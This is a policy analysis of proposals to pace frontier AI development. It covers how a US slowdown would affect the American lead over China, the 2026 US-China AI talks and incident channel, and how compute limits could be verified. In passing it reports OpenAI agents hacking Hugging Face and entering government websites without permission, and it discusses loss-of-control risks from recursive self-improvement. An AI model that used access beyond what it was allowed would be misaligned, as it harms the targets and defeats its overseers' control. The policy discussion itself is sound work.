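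OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the August delay to the Hugging Face attack and to early signs that a coming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. The two-week pause covered models that OpenAI meant to release, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. In September the company stopped training its most advanced models again after its agents entered government websites without permission. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI then held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent but "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

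Among the delays with a stated length, Anthropic's November delay is the longest, at six weeks or more. Amodei said that no incident had caused it and that he would extend it if security and alignment work fell behind. Anthropic also stops each new frontier model from doing research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work, and has paused new frontier releases until it gets better at spotting misuse.

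These delays probably set the United States back much less than they set back the companies. The national lead depends on the best American model, whoever makes it, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. If Anthropic falls six weeks behind Google, China is no closer to Google. A law that bound every American developer would remove this protection. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, quotes Amodei's view that such a law is the most effective way to pace AI, but objects that burdensome rules would protect Anthropic and other large companies from start-ups.

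OpenAI would also like its rivals to be bound by safety rules. In its *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman write that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and ask for shared safety standards. Outsiders can't easily check such claims. According to the Chinese financial outlet Yicai (第一财经), some readers suspected in August that a company could use safety to explain away a training run that had gone badly.

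### ChinaTalk's projection of a one-sided slowdown

A December 2026 ChinaTalk analysis considers how two kinds of unilateral American slowdown would affect Chinese AI. It starts from a Chinese lag of six to seven months, which would be 13 to 14 months without fast following.

The first is a limit on what companies use to develop their models, such as a cap on compute or on the use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects this to eliminate "a chunk of the US lead" but probably not all of it, mainly because each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. A company that gives up a large share of its chips therefore falls behind by less than one might expect.

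A rough estimate based on Institute for Progress (IFP) figures is that each doubling of the American compute advantage adds about 3.25 months to the American lead. If American developers gave up half their compute, a lead of 6.5 months would shrink to about 3.25. If they gave up three quarters, it would disappear. Chinese developers may also lose the chips they rent abroad, about a third of what they can use for their most advanced models. That would give the United States back about 1.9 months.

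This calculation leaves out two things that would help the United States. Fast following helps less as the follower gets closer, so China should find the last months of the lead harder to close. American companies would also produce fewer new ideas for Chinese companies to borrow, and *America First* argues that pacing American models would slow open models elsewhere for the same reason. However, the effect of a cap on automated research is much harder to estimate than that of a cap on chips, because nobody outside the companies knows how much of their progress now comes from automated research.

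ChinaTalk's second scenario is a longer release delay, which would give American companies more time to test each model. Suppose the best unreleased American model is nine months ahead of China's best, and American companies normally hold a model for two months. The public then sees a lead of seven months. If the companies hold each model for six months more, two extreme outcomes are possible:

- Chinese developers don't slow at all. The true lead stays at nine months, but the public sees a lead of only one.
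- Chinese developers slip by the full six months because they have only older models to learn from. The true lead grows to 15 months, and the public still sees seven.

ChinaTalk expects the true lead to hold steady and perhaps widen. A wider lead is close to the best case for the United States, because it would require Chinese developers to lose nearly all the benefit of fast following. They could still steal secrets, read published research and query older models.

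Withholding a model does, however, block some ways of copying it that other safeguards leave open. Hiding a model's reasoning does little to stop others from copying its programming ability, the skill that matters most for recursive self-improvement because AI research is mostly software work. ChinaTalk also reports that resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign servers, and that some sell their users' conversations as training data.

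A release delay isn't pacing, though, because American companies could use a withheld model to build its successor. The delay would leave time to protect the public from that model but little time to learn how to control the next one. It would also cost the companies revenue, which ChinaTalk says would not necessarily go to Chinese competitors. ChinaTalk suggests combining release delays with limits on compute.

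ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate AI without first getting an agreement with China. That seems right for the moderate measures it considers, but its argument doesn't extend to a halt in training.

### A worked example

A simple model shows how much depends on China's speed. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead, both countries now advance at the same rate, and the United States then runs at half speed for 12 months. It makes six months' worth of progress at today's rate. Let r be China's speed relative to its present rate, so China makes 12r months' worth. The lead at the end of the year is:

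7 + 6 − 12r = 13 − 12r months

If China keeps its present speed (r = 1), the lead falls to one month. If China slows to 70% of that speed (r = 0.7), the lead is 4.6 months. China catches up within the year only if it speeds up by more than about 8% (r above about 1.08).

These figures are months of progress at today's American speed. Epoch AI instead measures how long ago the United States was where China is now. At r = 0.7, China would end the year where the United States had been 2.8 months into the slowdown, so the measured lag would be 9.2 months. An official who watched only that number would think the lead had grown from seven months, when it had shrunk to 4.6.

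The starting lead matters as much as r. If the lead is nine months, as ChinaTalk estimates after counting unreleased models, the United States would still be three months ahead at r = 1.

### How fast China would keep going

The best evidence on r comes from Chinese companies that are already losing chips and access to American models. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. If each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot's r would be about 0.5. Zhipu planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but may now have to wait until the first quarter of 2027 or later, partly because American safeguards against distillation have improved. It released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the meantime.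 Both forecasts come from anonymous sources.

China as a whole would slow less than Moonshot. Mint reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance probably hold large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, and that middlemen might lease computing power in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan. By IFP's method, losing the rented third of their frontier compute would set Chinese developers back by about 1.9 months, which over a year is equivalent to an r of 0.84. If they also lost half of what IFP thinks they gain from distillation, r would be about 0.57.

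r could also rise again. Analysts expect Huawei's chips to fill part of the gap by 2027, according to Lin, in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. Zhang Yi, who founded the research firm iiMedia, expects the curbs to put acute pressure on Chinese developers in the short term but to speed up the switch to domestic chips (The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*). Beijing could also admit the Nvidia chips now sitting in Hong Kong, or pool the chips that Chinese companies already own.

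An r of 0.6 to 0.9 seems reasonable for 2027 if Washington enforces its new rule on rented chips. In the worked example, that would leave a lead of about two to six months. Most of this fall in r would come from American restrictions and would happen even if American companies kept going at full speed. By slowing down, the United States would then use up some of the lead that the restrictions had just enlarged, which is roughly what Amodei proposes.

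OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training for weeks in the autumn of 2026, yet by late November American models looked further ahead of Chinese ones than they had in July. This is weak evidence about the effects of a national slowdown, because the pauses were short and other American companies kept going, but it does count against the idea that every lost week lets China catch up.

### Why a full or long pause is harder to sustain

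The same model gives the number of months before a seven-month lead runs out.

| American speed | r = 1 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters | 28 | Never | Never |
| Half | 14 | 35 | Never |
| Full pause | 7 | 10 | 14 |

If the United States slowed to half speed, it would still be advancing, so a modest fall in r could preserve much of its lead. During a full pause, any Chinese progress would shrink the lead. Even if China slowed to half its present speed, the lead would be gone in 14 months.

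The table may be too pessimistic about a pause, because copying would help Chinese developers less as they approached a fixed target. Mowshowitz also doubts that they would push far beyond it once they reached it.

A pause of several years, though, would weaken the American position. It would move the decisive period in AI towards the 2030s, when the AI Futures Project thinks China could be making its own chips in large numbers. American companies would also lose revenue and researchers during the pause, and would lobby to end it.

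### Other estimates of what caution would cost

The AI Futures Project also describes a scenario in which China stays only three to six months behind through 2028 because it pools most of its chips. From there, a year at half speed would leave the United States level with China or up to three months behind at r = 1, and 0.6 to 3.6 months ahead at r = 0.7. The project expected the pooling to begin in 2026, but there is still no sign of it.

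Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten reached a much more reassuring answer in November 2025, because he was asking about much weaker rules. The state laws he considered require companies to test for dangerous abilities, publish their safety policies and protect whistleblowers. Two non-profits that already ran such tests had budgets of about $5 million and $15 million a year. He guessed that a large company might spend $25 million, which is at most a thousandth of the $25 billion or more that he expected GPT-6 to cost. People at AI companies told him that staff time and delay would bring the total closer to 1%, and he added another 1% for a later round of rules, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

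On those figures, a tenfold American advantage in compute becomes about 9.8-fold. Alexander equates the tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, so the rules would shorten the lead by three to six days. A 10% burden would shorten it by two weeks to a month. He contrasts these effects with a proposal to sell China advanced Nvidia chips freely, which by IFP's calculation would have cut the advantage to about twofold. He also thinks some safety rules would help the United States compete, since tighter security at data centres makes it harder for Chinese spies to steal models.

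The measures under discussion a year later are more burdensome. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models during training and testing adds about 20% to the compute they use for that work, according to Yicai. Even if this applied to all of a company's compute, it would shorten the lead by less than a month under IFP's method. Amodei's waiting period could shorten the lead far more. If a company built two frontier models a year and each wait delayed the next model by its full 60 to 90 days, the company would lose four to six months a year, slowing it to close to half speed. The actual loss should be smaller, because its researchers could keep working with the previous model's help.

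Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, describes two futures that differ mainly in how strictly Washington limits chips and distillation. With stricter limits, the United States is 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and with looser ones it is only a few months ahead. If China didn't slow, the United States could work at half speed for two years before losing a 12-month lead, but for only six months before losing a three-month lead. Anthropic argues that a close contest also makes caution less likely, because companies feel more pressure to release models early and governments become reluctant to regulate. Anthropic would benefit commercially from the restrictions it recommends, and the 12-to-24-month figure is its own projection of the lead they could produce.

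### How recursive self-improvement changes the value of a few months

All these calculations assume that each month of progress is worth about the same. That assumption fails if AI begins to do most of the work of improving AI. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned in November that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027 (The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*). David Sacks, quoted by 80,000 Hours, says that "every month counts" with a lead of six to nine months, and faster progress would make each month count for more.

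Suppose automated research lets American companies move at twice today's speed while China keeps its present rate. In six months, a seven-month lead would grow to 13 months' worth of today's progress. If the United States instead paced itself at half the new speed, it would move as fast as it does now and keep its seven-month lead, but give up the additional six months. This may be part of what Amodei means when he writes that progress under pacing "will still seem fast".

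The dangerous case is the reverse, in which the United States limits automated research and China doesn't. If Chinese companies sped up to one and a half times their present pace while American companies slowed to half of theirs, a seven-month lead would be gone in seven months. China's shortage of chips makes this less likely, because automated researchers still need compute to test their ideas. Anthropic argues that an advantage in compute compounds for this reason. But a Chinese company that found a much more efficient way to automate research could catch up despite the shortage, and the US government might not notice for some months.

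Faster progress also makes those same months more valuable for safety. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full recursive self-improvement might make people more likely to lose control of AI. If so, researchers will most need extra time just before self-improvement begins, when a government that fears China will be least willing to give them that time. A waiting period written into law beforehand would at least spare officials from deciding under pressure whether to wait.

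### How large a lead would be enough

Qian doubts that any lead would persuade Washington to slow down. People there told her that tighter chip controls and measures against distillation would make them more comfortable with pacing, but the policies they favour have no stopping point. In practice, she writes, they want a lead on the principle of "the larger, the better". She thinks this reflects anxiety more than capability, and she expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI.

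Some of the Chinese advantages behind this anxiety would matter very little in a slowdown of a year or two. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and spare power can't replace missing chips. China's strength in putting AI into factories and robots is a better reason for concern. That strength would exist whether or not American companies slowed work on their largest models, though a smaller American lead at the frontier would offset less of it.

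Amodei replies that a large lead gives democracies "breathing room". This is reasonable up to a point, because the measured lag can be wrong by two or three months, China may have models that nobody has seen, and r is a guess. A government that slowed by exactly the length of its lead would have no margin if any of these turned out worse than expected.

But a margin for error can be stated in months. A year at half speed uses up six months of lead if China doesn't slow. Adding three months for mistakes gives nine, which is about ChinaTalk's estimate of the true lead now. A larger margin or a shorter slowdown would also be defensible. Qian's criticism applies to officials who won't name any figure, since no test result could then satisfy them. They could answer her by committing in advance to slow down once the lead passed a stated number of months on specified tests.

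They would also have to say what the lead is for. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities the United States needs to lead in, by how much and for how long, and how China would react to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. A wider lead makes a one-sided slowdown safer, but it could also frighten Beijing into trying harder. The New Indian Express makes a related point about Roussel and colleagues' model, in which the leader pauses and the follower sprints. In that model, the follower stops sprinting when it comes to fear losing control of AI, but a shortage of chips doesn't make it stop.

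## Whether China and the United States could slow down together

If both countries slowed, the United States wouldn't have to use up its lead. But each government would need some way to tell that the other had slowed, and each would want something in return. By late November 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of incidents, but not to slow anything down.

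### The talks from 2024 to September 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says the discussion drifted into politics and trade because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi both said that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither president made his restraint depend on the other's, because each thought the policy wise anyway. A slowdown would be much harder to agree on, since neither government wants to slow down alone.

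MacCarthy and Schonander trace the renewed talks to April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so they could strengthen their defences. None of these organisations was Chinese, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request to use the model.

Trump visited Beijing in May, but neither government mentioned AI in its main written account of the summit. The Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) lists the Middle East, Ukraine and Korea as subjects the leaders discussed, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) is mostly about trade. Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. On May 19 the ministry's spokesperson,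 Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue on AI between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He spoke of developing and governing AI but did not mention non-state actors.

Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng chaired the first round in September, according to the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網 (udn). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that they held it during trade consultations.

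Xi's state visit to Washington a few days later produced the firmest results so far. Both governments reported the same two steps in almost the same words: a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's version, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives China's.

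The White House wrote that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "AI", but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. Trump uses the new term for all AI because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. So when American officials describe a dialogue on superintelligence, they don't necessarily mean AI far more capable than people.

Neither president went to the summit seeking a slowdown. Trump wrote beforehand that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi emphasized risk more and said that people must always control AI.

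### What the incident channel covers

Bessent said in a speech on November 10 that the channel should carry rapid warnings about serious incidents (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The two governments also still have to define an AI incident and decide which ones to report, according to the Spanish technology site Xataka.

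The channel's usefulness will depend on those details. For example, a narrow definition might have excluded the July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, because the target was a private American company. A broad one might have required a warning while OpenAI was still working out what had happened, and American officials might hesitate to tell Beijing about a weakness in an American model.

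The Center for American Progress had proposed five results for the September talks, including the channel. The other four were a shared definition of a "genuine security threat", a working group on pacing, a commitment to publish research on controlling AI, and a joint presidential statement on loss of control. Neither government's list includes any of them.

### The November meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details of what the guardrails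 would cover or when the two governments would negotiate them.

Bessent also described a more specific agreement that day, on military uses of AI. He said at one point that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and at another only that no "major military operation" should begin without a person, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A drone that picks its own target breaks the first rule but may not break the second. Neither government put the agreement into a written statement after the talks, according to VOA. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

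| Meeting | What both governments confirmed | What one side said |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A dialogue on AI | Keep powerful models from non-state actors (Bessent) |
| Washington, September 2026 | A continuing dialogue and an incident channel | Use the term "super intelligence" (White House) |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No specific measure on AI | Joint guardrails (Trump); humans in military decisions (Bessent); coordination on safety risks (Xi) |

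Chinese state media repeated Trump's remark about guardrails. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), the trade professor Cui Fan said that Washington seemed to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. That is a fair description of American policy, since Trump also said "Whoever wins SI wins" at the press conference where he mentioned guardrails.

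The two governments set the next round of the dialogue for November 27, again within the trade talks. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research thought a scandal over Nvidia chips diverted to China had probably made progress on AI safety less likely. She said in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that Beijing could see American officials fighting over chip policy and didn't know whom to talk to.

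### China's answer to the calls for a slowdown

Chinese experts saw the September calls for a slowdown as an attempt to contain China. In the state-run Global Times, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes several who thought that Amodei and the officials who rejected his plan both wanted to preserve American dominance. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that no company would really slow down and that "they all want others to slow down while they keep running".

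Ma was wrong about the companies, since OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for a time in September and Anthropic later delayed its next model. But the suspicion of containment has a basis, because Amodei asked for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation in the same essay where he asked for a slowdown. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the plan would slow China more than the United States.

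Senior Chinese scientists gave a more constructive answer at a forum in Hong Kong, where much of the debate was about recursive self-improvement. Gao Wen, the government adviser who says that development comes first, proposed rules on how reliable AI systems must be. According to Xataka, he would limit only systems that might exceed their design or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, wanted the pace to depend on evidence and the market. His model was civil aviation, which has strict safety rules and compulsory incident reports but no halt to innovation.

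Regulating AI like civil aviation would be stricter than it sounds. Regulators certify a new type of aircraft before it carries passengers, and they can ground it afterwards. In March 2019, China's regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX two days before the American regulator did. A similar system for AI would require a company to show that a model was safe before using it. China has no such rule for models that companies use only internally.

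The Chinese government has refused a general slowdown, but some of its behaviour looks like bargaining. Before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV published a post that many people read as a list of Chinese conditions. In it, CCTV asked for a distinction between "a genuine security threat" and "merely technological competition". It also asked Washington to prove that any rules would bind American companies equally, and suggested that outsiders audit Anthropic. The Center for American Progress thinks American law already meets much of the second condition, partly because Illinois will require outside audits of frontier developers from 2028. One state's law may not satisfy Beijing, especially when the audits are more than a year away.

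China's answer probably has more to do with a different view of the risk than with bargaining. Amodei wants all frontier AI development to slow down because nobody can be sure in advance which model will be dangerous. Gao wants to find the dangerous systems and restrict those. A governance institute at Fudan University calls development and security "the two wings of a bird" and mentions models that could attack critical infrastructure, but it asks countries to guard mainly against misuse.

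The two positions overlap on recursive self-improvement. An AI that rebuilds itself without human checks could easily exceed its design or change its goals, so Gao's exception covers part of what Amodei wants to slow by law. Gao only advises the government, and limits on such systems would not amount to a pause, but American negotiators could ask whether Beijing would accept them. Chinese officials would seem to be bargaining if they demanded chips before discussing the limits, and refusing if they rejected them whatever Washington offered.

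Beijing also has a selfish reason to reach an agreement. The Center for American Progress argues that a rogue AI could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, and that the Party probably thinks such an AI is more likely to come from a hurried American company than from a Chinese one. The Party can give orders to Chinese companies, but it would need Washington to restrain American ones.

### What an agreement would have to limit

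Some kinds of slowdown are harder to check than others. A release delay is the easiest to check, because anyone can see whether a company has released a new model, but it does little to slow development. Checking a pause on training larger models requires each side to know where the other's chips are and roughly what they are being used for. A limit on recursive self-improvement is the hardest to check, because it restricts how a company uses its own models internally.

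For a pause, the two countries could set a ceiling on the number of calculations in one training run. The time a run takes is:

ceiling ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved)

A ceiling could be set, for example, at 10^27 calculations, 100 times the level at which the European Union imposes extra duties. An H100 chip can perform 989 trillion calculations a second, and a developer might achieve 40% of that.

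| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach the ceiling | Electricity for the chips alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 month | 700 megawatts |
| 100,000 | 10 months | 70 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 8 years | 7 megawatts |

A developer who wanted to break the limit within a year would need nearly 100,000 chips. A data centre of that size is hard to hide from satellites because of its cooling equipment and power lines. But 100,000 chips is about 2% of the 4.6 million H100-equivalents that the Institute for Progress estimates China has. No count of Chinese chips is accurate to within 2%, partly because of smuggling.

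A ceiling on calculations would also become less effective over time. Better methods let a developer train an equally capable model with less computing, so negotiators would have to lower the ceiling every year or so. Reinforcement learning creates another loophole because much of the work consists of a model attempting tasks, which resembles serving customers. A developer can also spread that work over several smaller sites.

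### Which checks exist

Each government can already do some checking without the other's permission.

| Check | What it could reveal | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs | Where large data centres are | In use |
| Sales and customs records | Roughly how many chips a country has | In use, but they miss smuggled chips |
| Tests of released models | Whether capabilities have jumped | In use |
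| Compulsory location reports from chips | Whether chips have moved | Proposed |
| Inspectors in data centres | What the chips are doing | Proposed |
| Checks on training records | Whether a run was as large as declared | Proposed |

These checks would probably catch a large, open violation, such as a huge new data centre followed by a much better model. They would not catch a company that trained a model in an existing data centre and kept it secret, because someone would have to go inside the data centre to detect that.

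An inspector could compare a data centre's electricity use with the work it had declared. The developer could also save copies of a model at intervals during training, and the inspector could rerun a short stretch to check whether the records were genuine. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a system like this in 2023. To rerun training, the inspector would need access to the model and its training data, which companies regard as their most valuable secrets. Reruns would also show each side how capable the other's models were, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, that knowledge can make a close race more dangerous. Neutral inspectors who reported only whether a developer had kept to the limit would reduce both problems.

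Chips could do some of the reporting, but China is unlikely to trust American chips to do it. Beijing held back Nvidia's H200s partly because it feared hidden vulnerabilities, and a chip that reports its location to a foreign government would raise a similar concern.

Even the first step, declaring how many chips each country has, would embarrass the Chinese government. The Institute for Progress estimates that smugglers supplied about a fifth of China's compute. If China declared its chips honestly, it would therefore be admitting to roughly 900,000 smuggled ones and might help American prosecutors find the suppliers, so the United States might have to offer an amnesty.

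The new American limits on rented computing may also make a joint slowdown harder to verify. The chips that Chinese developers rent abroad, such as those in Malaysia, are in countries that cooperate with Washington, often in data centres that depend on American licences. If the developers lose access to those chips and train on Huawei's instead, more of their work will move to places that American inspectors cannot visit.

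Both countries could accept inspectors if their leaders wanted an agreement badly enough, but neither has offered to. They should not give up inspections to reach an agreement faster. The ban on biological weapons did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it for years before anyone could prove it.

### Whether to trade chip controls

China regards American chip controls as containment and wants them relaxed, or at least not extended. Amodei and many other American supporters of pacing want them tightened. A Chinese official who accepted a slowdown on Amodei's terms would be agreeing to stay behind the United States and to have fewer chips.

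The case for relaxing chip export controls in exchange for a slowdown is that Washington has little else that Beijing wants as much. A joint slowdown would also weaken the reason for the controls, since extra chips are less dangerous if neither side may use them to train larger models. Legally sold chips are easier to track than smuggled ones, and Washington could require buyers to keep them in data centres open to inspectors.

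Some chips would be a cheap thing to offer. The January rule on H200 sales would allow up to 890,000 of them, about 19% of China's present compute. By the Institute for Progress's method, in which each doubling is worth 3.25 months, they would shorten the American lead by:

3.25 × log₂(1.19) ≈ 0.8 months

The loss would be somewhat larger if China's leading developers got all the chips. If the United States spent a year at half speed and China didn't slow, the US lead would shrink by six months, so letting China have the chips would be well worth the loss if China agreed to slow down in return and kept to the agreement.

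But Beijing has already turned down most of the H200s. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that there had been "a paucity of orders" for them. More advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and foreign memory would be worth much more to China, but allowing China to buy them would also be a much bigger concession for the United States. If the agreement collapsed, China could resume training within days, while Washington couldn't take back a lithography machine, which would go on making chips for years.

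Export controls also make an American slowdown safer, whether or not China agrees to one. If Washington traded them away and China then cheated, the United States would have lost its lead and the main thing that protects it. MacCarthy and Schonander say the United States "should not even be contemplating" such a trade and want safety talks to leave the controls out. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants tighter controls, agrees that the talks should leave them out, and he doesn't think tighter controls would prevent cooperation on safety.

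McGuire and the Brookings writers disagree about how much the talks should try to achieve. McGuire wants an agreement that limits Chinese AI development and puts "modest constraints" on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander would only exchange methods for testing and controlling models, at least until the two sides trust each other more. They borrow Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment's idea of "parallel" action, in which each country adopts safeguards for its own reasons and tells the other about them. That could work for testing, where each country benefits even if the other does nothing. It is much less promising for a slowdown, because each government would be giving up something it values in the hope that the other would too.

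Keeping chips out of the talks will be difficult. Bessent and He run the AI dialogue alongside the trade talks, and the Commerce Department, which writes the chip controls, also has a say in American trade policy. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the department tightened the rules on rented computing, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that the MATCH Act, a bill to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, would probably cross "a pretty big red line" for China.

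Washington could start smaller by promising to add no new controls while China allowed inspections. Alicia Garcia Herrero of the bank Natixis says in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls", so Beijing might accept the offer. The United States would keep its existing controls and could add more if China broke its word. The offer is vulnerable because it depends on Congress as well as the president. Democrats won both chambers in November, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects a more competitive, tit-for-tat relationship once they take their seats in January. The trade truce expires on January 10 unless the two governments extend it again.

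### Other countries

Trump prefers to deal with China one-on-one. The day before he announced guardrails for "the two of us", he told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Xi wants a larger forum. In 2025 he promoted a World AI Cooperation Organisation that could set governance rules, as Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reported. He opened it in July 2026, and American officials see it as a Chinese attempt to write the world's rules. A separate international network of AI safety institutes, launched in 2024, left China out.

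Two newer proposals include more countries but require little of them. On November 9 six governments, including those of France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings of serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The signers included OpenAI and Anthropic but not the American or Chinese government. Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. Such a framework could eventually provide the neutral inspectors that an agreement between the United States and China would need.

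An agreement between the United States and China would cover nearly all frontier training today, so most other countries wouldn't need to sign at first. The exceptions are Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which make the chips or supply the parts and machines for them, and Malaysia and its neighbours, which house many of the data centres that Chinese companies rent.

Other countries would matter more the longer a slowdown lasted. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, a model that needs 100,000 chips now would need about 3,700 in three years. Many governments and companies could afford that many chips, and few inspectors would notice them. Developers might also move from the United States or China to a country that hadn't signed the agreement. A one-year slowdown could probably work without other countries, but one that lasted five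 years or more would need most of them to join.
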